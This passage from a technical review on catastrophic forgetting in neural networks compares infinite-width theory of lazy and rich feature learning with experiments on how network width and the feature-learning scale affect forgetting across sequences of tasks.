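where the inner sum runs over the training inputs x′ of task j. The step function S_j(t) is 1 while the network trains on task j and 0 otherwise. Only the current task drives the output, but the kernel K_t carries its effect to the inputs of every other task.

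K_t is the NTK at time t, without the factor 1/γ² that the learning rate cancels. It consists of a feature kernel Φ_t and a gradient kernel G_t:

K_t(x, x′) = Φ_t(x, x′) + G_t(x, x′) x·x′/D,

Φ_t(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(h_i(x)) φ(h_i(x′)),

G_t(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ a_i² φ′(h_i(x)) φ′(h_i(x′)).

As before, the first term comes from the readout weights and the second from the hidden weights. In the lazy limit neither kernel changes, and the equation reduces to the chain of kernel regressions. In rich training both kernels change throughout, so task 2 starts with a kernel shaped by task 1 and changes it further.

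With two tasks, the loss on task 1 (half the summed squared error) changes during task 2 at the rate

−Σ Δ_t(x) K_t(x, x′) Δ_t(x′),

where x runs over the inputs of task 1 and x′ over those of task 2. If the network has fitted task 1 exactly, every Δ_t(x) is 0 at the switch and the loss does not rise at first. Suppose the network then has to raise its output at x′, and the kernel between x and x′ is positive. The output at x rises above its label, Δ_t(x) turns negative while Δ_t(x′) is still positive, and the loss on task 1 grows. The rate can also be negative, in which case training on task 2 repairs some of the damage.

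### Each neuron as an independent draw

These equations still involve all N neurons through the two kernels. As N goes to infinity, Graldi and colleagues show that every neuron becomes an independent draw from the same random process:

h(x, t) = χ(x) + γ0 ∫ Σ_j S_j(s) Σ Δ_s(x′) a(s) φ′(h(x′, s)) (x·x′/D) ds,

a(t) = ξ + γ0 ∫ Σ_j S_j(s) Σ Δ_s(x′) φ(h(x′, s)) ds.

The integrals run from 0 to t, and the inner sums again run over the inputs of task j. The initial values χ(x) and ξ are Gaussian. χ has covariance x·x′/D between inputs x and x′, and ξ has variance 1. The remaining terms are the changes caused by training, and they vanish when γ0 is 0.

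Neurons affect one another only through the errors Δ. At infinite width these errors are no longer random, so each neuron evolves independently given the errors. The errors depend on the outputs, the outputs on the kernels, and the kernels on averages over the neurons. For instance, Φ_t, which is a sum over N neurons at finite width, becomes the average of φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, t)) over the process. A solution must satisfy all these relations at once, which physicists call self-consistency.

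The derivation starts from a generating function for the random initial values. It imposes the definitions of χ and ξ as constraints under an integral and averages over the initial weights, which is easy because they are Gaussian. The kernels then enter as order parameters, and the generating function becomes an integral of exp(N·A), where A depends only on the kernels and the process for a single neuron. As N grows, the integral concentrates where A is stationary, and there each kernel equals an average over the single-neuron process.

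This calculation needs no replicas because the generating function is 1 by construction when its source terms are zero, so there is no random factor 1/Z to average. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that the technique is not entirely rigorous, but for γ0 = 1 it recovered equations that Greg Yang and Edward Hu had derived another way. Taheri and colleagues have rigorous bounds on forgetting only for lazy training, and they describe extending them to feature learning as a challenging open problem.

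The result for task sequences covers networks with one hidden layer. Lauditi and colleagues point out that in these networks, task 1 affects later training only through each neuron's values of h and a when training switches to task 2. In deeper networks, the same random matrix carries signals forwards and gradients backwards, so a neuron's activity also depends on its earlier responses. The equations must then keep the whole history of both tasks.

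### Why the solved examples are so small

In general, the theory needs kernels that compare every pair of images at every pair of time steps. Memory grows with the square of the product of the number of images and the number of steps, and computing time grows with the cube of that product. Two tasks with 30 images and 1,000 steps each give a kernel with more than 14 billion entries.

Graldi and colleagues therefore used 30 MNIST images, three per digit, and two tasks when they solved the equations for many values of γ0. The second task shuffled all the pixels. They represented the infinite population by 3,000 sampled neurons and advanced them in small time steps. Their main text says the computation grows with the cube of the number of tasks, but in Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula it grows with the cube of the number of time steps. Extra tasks require more computation because they add both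 time steps and images.

With one hidden layer, a program can solve the equations for more than thirty images. It can follow sampled neurons without storing kernels for every pair of times, because each neuron's current state is enough to continue the calculation. Lauditi and colleagues solved equations of this type with 1,000 examples in the first task and 100 in the second.

Graldi and colleagues also solved the theory for one sequence of four fully shuffled tasks at γ0 = 1 and compared the solution with a trained ReLU network of width 4,096. The theory closely matched the losses on all four tasks, the kernels between tasks and the distributions of the neurons' inputs, which had developed heavy tails. It also matched a measure of how well the features separated each task's labels. The separation for each task improved only while the network trained on that task and declined during the others.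 The network was therefore losing features that suited the old task, in addition to any change in its readout.

### Forgetting stays low, then rises

Graldi and colleagues define a relative forgetting rate to compare networks that learn a task to different levels. For each task except the last, they subtract the accuracy at the end of the sequence from the best accuracy reached before the final task, then divide by that best accuracy. The rate is the average of these ratios. A drop from 100 to 80 per cent gives a ratio of 20 per cent, while a smaller drop from 40 to 30 per cent gives 25 per cent.

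The rate does not correct for guessing. In a two-class task, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a network that began at 90 per cent and forgot everything would have a rate of about 44 per cent. This matters little when γ0 varies within one benchmark, but rates are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. For the infinite-width calculations, Graldi and colleagues use the training loss instead of accuracy.

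Their main experiment used Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. They trained a six-layer residual network on each task for five passes through the data, with a separate readout for each task. To measure how much the features moved, they computed the similarity between the network's responses to each pair of images from an earlier task, then compared these similarities before and during training on later tasks.

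At width 4,096, the features hardly changed when γ0 was small. Above a threshold region, they changed more as γ0 increased, and forgetting followed almost the same curve. Feature change and forgetting were strongly correlated across widths and values of γ0. Forgetting also rose with γ0 in the infinite-width solution for shuffled MNIST.

Kernel theories predict the low forgetting at small γ0 on Split-CIFAR10, because separate readouts become independent in wide lazy networks. Forgetting begins to rise where features move enough to break that independence. Shuffled MNIST has a single readout, so its tasks can interfere even when the features are fixed.

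Some of the steepness may come from the learning rate, which grows with γ0². Alexander Atanasov and co-workers found that this scaling suits lazy networks but makes the steps too large in rich ones. Graldi and colleagues raise this possible explanation but do not test it. Step size is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because longer training in the neural tangent parameterisation also increased both feature movement and forgetting.

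### A case with an exact solution

A small calculation, which is not in any of these papers, shows what γ0 does when the training steps are infinitely small. Take an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer. Each task has one example with label 1, and the two inputs have length 1 (after division by √D) and overlap c. The process for the neurons then reduces to a few averages. After both tasks, the output on the first example is c + v, so

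F(2,1) = (c + v − 1)²,

v = (1 − c²) √{[s + 1 − (s − 1)c² + Q] / (2(s + 1))},

where s = √(1 + γ0²) and Q² = [s + 1 + (s − 1)c²]² + 4γ0²(1 − c²). The number s is the factor by which task 1 increases the feature kernel along its own input, as Bordelon and Pehlevan derived for a single task. The formula gives:

| γ0 | F(2,1) for c = 0.1 | F(2,1) for c = 0.5 | F(2,1) for c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |
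| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0628 | 0.0081 |
| 0.3 | 0.0101 | 0.0655 | 0.0082 |
| 1 | 0.0258 | 0.0845 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 0.0676 | 0.1208 | 0.0093 |

The first row contains values of c²(1 − c)², the formula for fixed features. Graldi and colleagues obtain the same dependence on overlap for the lazy limit of a linear network. Up to γ0 = 0.1, forgetting barely differs from its value in the lazy limit. By γ0 = 1, it has tripled for the dissimilar inputs but risen by only 6 per cent for the similar ones.

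The increase comes from v, the part of the output that depends on the component of the first input perpendicular to the second. Task 2 cannot change v in lazy training. Once features move, the same neurons respond to both directions, and learning the second example pushes the output for the first input too high.

More feature learning can also reduce forgetting in this example. If the second label is −1 and c = 0.5, task 2 lowers the old output, and the increase in v partly offsets the drop. F(2,1) falls from 0.56 at γ0 = 0 to 0.50 at γ0 = 1. The positive correlation in the experiments is therefore an empirical result about those tasks and networks and does not follow from the equations alone.

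### The best amount of feature learning

Low forgetting is of little use if the network learns each task badly. On Split-CIFAR10, Graldi and colleagues found that raising γ0 from very small values quickly reduced the error on newly learned tasks and added little forgetting. Above about 0.1, learning improved only slightly more and forgetting rose steeply. The final error, averaged over all tasks, was lowest near γ0 = 0.1. When they trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always helped.

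The best value of γ0 was about the same at every width tested. In the small shuffled-MNIST problem it was also near 0.1, both in finite networks and in the infinite-width solution. One could therefore tune γ0 on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use the result in a wide one. The best value also carried over between depths under the modified scaling that keeps feature learning constant as layers are added, but it depended on depth under the ordinary maximal update scaling. A convolutional network without skip connections gave results similar to those of the residual network.

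This transfer is useful in practice only if the tasks stay the same, because the best γ0 depends on how similar the tasks are to one another. *Exploring the Limits of Feature Learning in Continual Learning* (2024) had already reported this dependence empirically.

### Which way similarity moves the transition

Graldi and colleagues write in their abstract that high feature learning helps only when tasks are highly similar. In their list of contributions, they write that when tasks are less similar, forgetting rises at a larger γ0 and the best γ0 is also larger. These statements conflict, because the second would favour rich training for dissimilar tasks.

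Their measurements support the abstract. They trained a residual network of width 4,096 on sequences of five shuffled-MNIST tasks, varying the fraction of pixels left in place. When the tasks shared more pixels, the features moved less at any given γ0, forgetting began to rise at a larger γ0, and the best γ0 moved towards 1. The direction in the contributions list is evidently a slip, since the recommendation that follows it, lazy training for very dissimilar tasks, agrees with the measurements. The exact solution above shows the same trend, as forgetting at c = 0.9 hardly depends on γ0.

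A second experiment used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and varied the number of classes per task from 2 to 40. Graldi and colleagues treat tasks with more classes as more similar, because their images are more diverse and overlap more. The best γ0 again moved towards 1 as the number of classes grew. This result is harder to interpret than that of the pixel experiment, because a 40-class task also has twenty times as many images as a 2-class task, and the network trains on it for correspondingly longer.

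With many classes per task, forgetting rose and then fell as γ0 increased. At large γ0, the features changed during the first task, but the network was nearly lazy from then on, apparently because the later tasks could use the features it had already learned. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect.

It suggests that γ0 may not need to be the same for the whole sequence. With separate values γ1 and γ2, as in Lauditi and colleagues' theory, a network could learn a broad first task richly and the rest lazily. In their example, an intermediate γ2 worked best, but the first task was a single linear function, which offers far fewer reusable features than 40 classes of photographs.

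### A crossover, not a strict phase transition

The theory shows no sign of a strict phase transition at any positive γ0, although such a transition would be perfectly sharp at infinite width. In the linear example, the growth factor s of the feature kernel exceeds 1 by 0.005 per cent at γ0 = 0.01, 0.5 per cent at 0.1 and 41 per cent at 1. This curve is smooth, but it looks flat and then suddenly steep when γ0 varies over several powers of ten.

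For small γ0, Graldi and colleagues expand the forgetting of a two-layer linear network as

forgetting = lazy value + γ0² × correction + smaller terms.

The term linear in γ0 is zero. The expansion starts smoothly from the lazy limit, but it cannot describe large γ0, and they did not calculate the correction after long training on task 2. The expansion therefore supports a gradual crossover at small γ0 but does not rule out a sharp change elsewhere, for instance when training time or the number of examples also goes to infinity.

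Graldi and colleagues mostly write of a "lazy–rich transition" and use "phase transition" only for a measure of the loss surface. For the combined loss on all tasks so far, they summed the curvatures in all weight directions and divided by the number of weights. The result was small and positive at low γ0 but turned negative near γ0 = 0.2, and the negative values grew in magnitude with width. A true transition would be expected to strengthen with system size in this way. However, dividing by the number of weights can distort comparisons between widths, and they call these results preliminary.

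Exact solutions for finite networks also point to a continuum between lazy and rich training. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves two-layer linear networks whose layers start with different weight scales, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. A component of the task with strength S evolves at a rate that depends on √(S² + b²/4), where b measures the initial imbalance between the layers. A large imbalance makes training lazy, while a small one allows it to be rich.

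Their solution also shows that feature learning depends on the relative scales of the layers as well as the overall output scale. Even with small initial weights, a large difference in scale between layers can make training lazy. Graldi and colleagues start all layers with the same weight variance in their parameterisation, so the best γ0 could differ from 0.1 in a network with different relative scales.

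## Does a wider network forget less? Predictions against trained networks

The solved models differ in their predictions of how width affects forgetting. In a lazy network with a single head, widening brings forgetting closer to the kernel-regression value, which is usually above zero. In a lazy network with a separate head for each task, forgetting goes to zero as width grows. If features keep changing during training at any width, forgetting approaches a limit that depends on γ0, and that limit need not be lower than the forgetting of a narrow network. Measurements on trained networks also conflict.

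### Short training favours width

In an early experiment, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image networks on one set of CIFAR-10 classes and then another, with a separate head for each. Wider networks learned each task better, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width. Training on each task lasted 30 passes through the data, enough for the networks to classify every training image correctly.

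Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, a preprint published the following year, reached the opposite conclusion with only five passes per task. Their first benchmark, Rotated MNIST, has five tasks that turn the digits by 0 to 90 degrees, and they used a small fully connected ReLU network for it. Their second divides CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes. For this they used a ten-layer WideResNet, a residual network whose number of channels grows with a width factor. Forgetting here is the average drop in accuracy:

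| Benchmark | Width | Accuracy right after learning (%) | Forgetting (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 32 | 95.5 | 36.9 | 65.9 |
| | 128 | 96.0 | 31.5 | 70.8 |
| | 512 | 96.4 | 29.6 | 72.6 |
| | 2,048 | 96.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | factor 1 | 81.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| | factor 2 | 82.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| | factor 4 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 53.8 |
| | factor 8 | 87.5 | 29.4 | 59.7 |

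Wider networks do forget less, but forgetting falls slowly as width grows. On Rotated MNIST, each doubling of the width removed about 5 per cent of the forgetting. If that rate continued, halving the remaining 26.7 points would take a width of about 15 million.

Greater capacity alone does not explain why wider networks forget less. Mirzadeh and colleagues constructed two tasks on which a linear model forgets nothing, but a two-layer linear network, which can represent the same functions, can forget. The difference comes from how gradient descent moves the weights. The paper also shows that the old task's loss can rise by at most the distance the weights move times the loss's steepest slope within that distance. In the experiments, the weights of wider networks stayed relatively closer to the first task's solution, and the gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal. Both observations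 fit the kernel theories, in which wide networks are lazy.

### Longer training removes the benefit

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether networks of practical size are lazy. They first trained two-layer ReLU networks, orders of magnitude wider than those used in practice, on nine rotations of MNIST. Forgetting fell steadily as width increased, and the relative change in the weights approached zero, as the kernel theories predict.

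They then trained ten-layer WideResNets on split versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with either 5 or 50 passes per task and five random seeds. Wider networks forgot less with 5 passes, but this benefit disappeared with 50. The weights moved a long way even in very wide networks, so these networks were not in the kernel regime.

Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of width after short training to poor learning. In their runs, wider networks reached a lower peak accuracy and so had less accuracy to lose. This does not explain Mirzadeh's results, in which accuracy right after learning rose with width. On Split CIFAR-100, average forgetting as a share of that accuracy fell from 46 per cent at width factor 1 to 34 per cent at factor 8. The results may differ because Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the training settings for each width, whereas Wenger and colleagues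 used one learning rate for all their WideResNets. The benefit disappeared after 50 passes, which needs a separate explanation and agrees with the 2020 result for fully trained networks.

### A bound with diminishing returns

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tried to prove a theorem about the link between width and weight movement. In their model, each task has its own input and output layers but shares the layers in between with the other tasks, using a random fraction p of the neurons in those shared layers.

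They assume that the relative distance a layer moves during one task is at most proportional to N^(−β), where N is the number of active neurons. They estimate how many neurons two tasks share, then follow the resulting change through the layers. For a network of full width N, the average change in the old outputs after k further tasks is then at most

constant × k × N^(−β) × p^((1−2β)/2).

The constant depends on the depth, the data and the size of the weights. The theorem assumes the power law rather than deriving it from gradient descent, so its value depends on how well that assumption fits real networks.

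Guha and Lakshman fitted β = 0.31 on rotated MNIST and β = 0.12 on rotated Fashion-MNIST. With these values, doubling the width lowers the bound by 19 per cent on MNIST and 8 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Halving the bound requires a network about 9 times as wide on MNIST and over 300 times as wide on Fashion-MNIST. Letting each task use only half the neurons lowers the Fashion-MNIST bound by 23 per cent, a larger reduction than from doubling the width, but leaves less capacity for each task.

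Both values of β are well below ½, the value for a perfectly lazy network with a fixed training set. In such a network, the total movement of the weights stays roughly constant as N grows, while the largest singular value of a hidden weight matrix grows as √N in the neural tangent parameterisation. The fits therefore suggest that these networks were only partly lazy.

Guha and Lakshman tested widths up to 65,536 on four rotated image datasets, and each further increase helped less, as predicted. These diminishing returns are weak evidence for this bound. A lazy single-head network would also show them, because its forgetting levels off at the kernel-regression value as width grows, whereas the bound goes to zero if the constant stays fixed.

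### Holding feature learning fixed

*The Importance of Being Lazy* offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Widening a network makes it lazier in the neural tangent parameterisation but not in the maximal update parameterisation, so Graldi and his co-authors repeated the width experiment with both.

On Split-CIFAR10, forgetting fell with width in the neural tangent parameterisation but not in the maximal update parameterisation with γ0 = 1, where the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. The same contrast appeared on permuted MNIST with a two-layer network, where the finite networks approached the infinite-width solution for γ0 = 0 in the first parameterisation and for γ0 = 1 in the second.

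The two-example calculation from the previous section illustrates the difference. Let the inputs overlap by c = 0.1, and let γ0 either fall as 8/√N, as in the neural tangent parameterisation, or stay at 1. If one ignores the random fluctuations of finite networks, forgetting changes as follows:

| Width | γ0 | F(2,1) with falling γ0 | F(2,1) with γ0 fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |
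| 256 | 0.5 | 0.0134 | 0.0258 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.0095 | 0.0258 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.0084 | 0.0258 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0258 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few doublings, and no width brings forgetting below 0.0081.

Real finite networks fluctuate, and in Graldi's experiments the effect of these fluctuations on forgetting depended on γ0. In the two-layer network with 30 images, narrow networks forgot more than the infinite one when γ0 was small and less when it was large, so widening reduced forgetting at small γ0 and increased it at large γ0. The reversal occurred near the value of γ0 where features begin to move substantially. On Split-CIFAR10, width also reduced forgetting only below that point.

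Laziness alone does not explain this reversal, because the amount of feature movement showed no corresponding change in how it depends on width. Graldi and colleagues suspect that the shape of the loss surface is responsible. They leave for future work the question of how fast finite networks approach the infinite limit.

They also revisited the experiment of Wenger and colleagues, varying the length of training on Split-CIFAR10 in the neural tangent parameterisation. With longer training, features moved further and the benefit of width shrank. The training length that gave the lowest final error depended on width. This supports the view that long training takes a network out of the lazy regime even if its parameterisation favours that regime.

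### Pretrained networks and language models

Pretraining complicates this account. In the 2022 study by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Wenger and colleagues add that forgetting in that study also decreased as the pretraining dataset grew.

Graldi and colleagues found a similar pattern without a separate pretraining stage. When they divided TinyImageNet into five tasks of two classes each, width did not reduce forgetting. With five tasks of 40 classes each, where the pretraining effect means a rich network's features barely change after the first task, wider networks forgot less and had a lower final error. Whether width helps therefore seems to depend on how much the features change after the first task, rather than on how rich training is at the start.

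Language models are usually pretrained extensively before they are trained on a new task, so they are closer to this case than to networks trained from scratch. But comparing small and large language models would not properly test the width theories if the larger ones were also deeper or had been trained on more text. A proper test would vary the width while keeping the depth, the pretraining data and γ0 fixed.

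Recent theory on language models also leaves width out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents a generative model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour, with weight b on the old one. Fine-tuning only on examples of the new behaviour drives b to zero, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. When the two behaviours never produce the same output, the training loss contains the term −ln(1 − b), which is smallest at b = 0, so more capacity cannot prevent the forgetting. If a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, the loss is smallest at b = 0.1. Methods that train on the model's own outputs and aim at a target mixture of both behaviours avoid this collapse. These results suggest that the choice of objective could hide or outweigh an effect of width in language models.

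### What gradient descent can guarantee

Taheri and colleagues derive bounds on forgetting directly from gradient descent, without assuming a link between width and weight movement. Each of their K tasks has four clusters of inputs, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are orthogonal. The first two clusters have label 1 and the others −1, so no straight boundary can separate the labels. The centres of different tasks are also orthogonal. The network has one hidden layer with a quadratic activation function, and training changes only the hidden weights.

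After T steps per task at learning rate η, the training loss on an earlier task has risen by at most about

ηT√K / (D√P) + ηT√K / (D² × a power of log D) + η²T²K² / √N,

up to constants and logarithms. Only the last term depends on width. The first falls as the later tasks get more examples, and the second, which comes from noise in the inputs, falls only as the dimension D grows. A very wide network can therefore still forget.

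In the bound, longer training can also offset greater width. Doubling T quadruples the last term, and undoing this takes sixteen times the width. Doubling T also doubles the first two terms, and no increase in width can compensate for that. Longer training could thus increase forgetting even in a network that stays lazy, so the result of Wenger and colleagues does not by itself prove that features moved. Their measurements of the weights, and Graldi's of the features, are better evidence.

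A perturbation penalty does not improve these rates. Taheri and colleagues show that, in the linearised network, the penalty is equivalent to a smaller learning rate, which caps the product ηT at 1/λ, so it works like stopping training early.

The guarantee that forgetting vanishes as D grows holds with about D²K examples per task, D² steps and D⁸K⁴ neurons. For D = 10 and K = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 300 examples per task and 8.1 billion neurons, so the load is almost zero.

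Much narrower networks already show the predicted pattern. In simulations with three tasks, widening the network from 100 to 10,000 neurons generally helped, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. In another simulation with six tasks, doubling the number of training steps from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the loss on the first task right after the network learned it, but raised the loss on that task by the end of the sequence. Taheri and colleagues also see some of these effects in small transformers trained on artificial data.

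### More parameters without a wider layer

*Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) analyses linear regression, where the number of parameters equals the input dimension D. The model's features are fixed, so capacity matters only through the ratio r = P/D, which acts as the load.

For two unrelated rules of length 1, with no label noise, no rehearsal (replay) and r below 1, their formulas give a rise of r(1 + r) in the error on task 1 during task 2, and a final error of 1 − r² on task 2. At r = 0.5 both are 0.75. At r = 0.1 the rise is only 0.11, but the error on task 2 is 0.99, barely better than the error of 1 for a model that always outputs 0. The larger model forgets little because it has learned little, the same problem that Wenger and colleagues found in their short runs. Unlike enlarging this model, widening a real network does not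 add input dimensions that the same number of examples must cover.

The main claims of He and colleagues are about rehearsal and are less secure. Their formula implies that rehearsal has no effect on forgetting in models with fewer parameters than examples. A case with one parameter contradicts this. If the parameter's true value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, least squares on equal numbers of old and new examples gives about ½, so the error on the old task is about 0.25. Their formula gives an error of 1, as if the stored examples had the new task's labels.

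In their experiments on TinyImageNet, enlarging the store of old examples from nothing to its largest size, 50 per cent, raised the error on the newest of 20 tasks from 1.01 to 1.27. In several image benchmarks, forgetting first fell and then rose as the store grew. They compared different architectures but did not vary width separately, so these results do not show whether wider networks forget less.

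### Load or laziness?

Widening a network therefore has different effects in different experiments. At a fixed training-set size, it always lowers the load α = P/N, but whether it also makes the network lazier depends on the parameterisation and the length of training. In the loads below, P is the number of training images available for each task, and N for convolutional networks is the number of features that reach the readout.

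| Experiment | Load | Does widening make training lazier? | Forgetting as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh, Rotated MNIST | 1,875 to 29 | Yes | Falls |
| Mirzadeh, Split CIFAR-100 | 39 to 5 | Yes | Falls |
| Wenger, WideResNets, 50 passes | Falls | Too little to reach the kernel regime | No fall |
| Graldi, Split-CIFAR10, neural tangent | 156 at width 64, 2.4 at 4,096 | Yes | Falls |
| Graldi, Split-CIFAR10, maximal update | 156 at width 64, 2.4 at 4,096 | No | No fall |
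| Taheri, simulations | Falls a hundredfold | Yes | Falls, then levels off |
| He, linear regression without rehearsal | Falls | Features are always fixed | Falls, but less is learned |

Graldi's two Split-CIFAR10 experiments best separate the effects of load and laziness, because the load depends on width in the same way in both. Forgetting fell with width only in the experiment where the network also became lazier. This suggests that, at loads well above 1, wider networks forget less because they are lazier, and that lowering the load alone does not reduce forgetting.

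This does not settle what happens below a load of 1. There, a new readout can fit its task without any change to the hidden layers, so a network with separate heads could in principle forget nothing. Graldi's 30-image networks had loads below 1 at any width above 30, but they used a single head. Guha and Lakshman's networks had separate heads, and at their greatest width, 65,536, the 60,000 MNIST images give a load of 0.92. Guha and Lakshman report shrinking gains from width, not an end to forgetting. However, they trained every layer, and gradient descent can change the hidden weights even when the readout alone could fit the new task.
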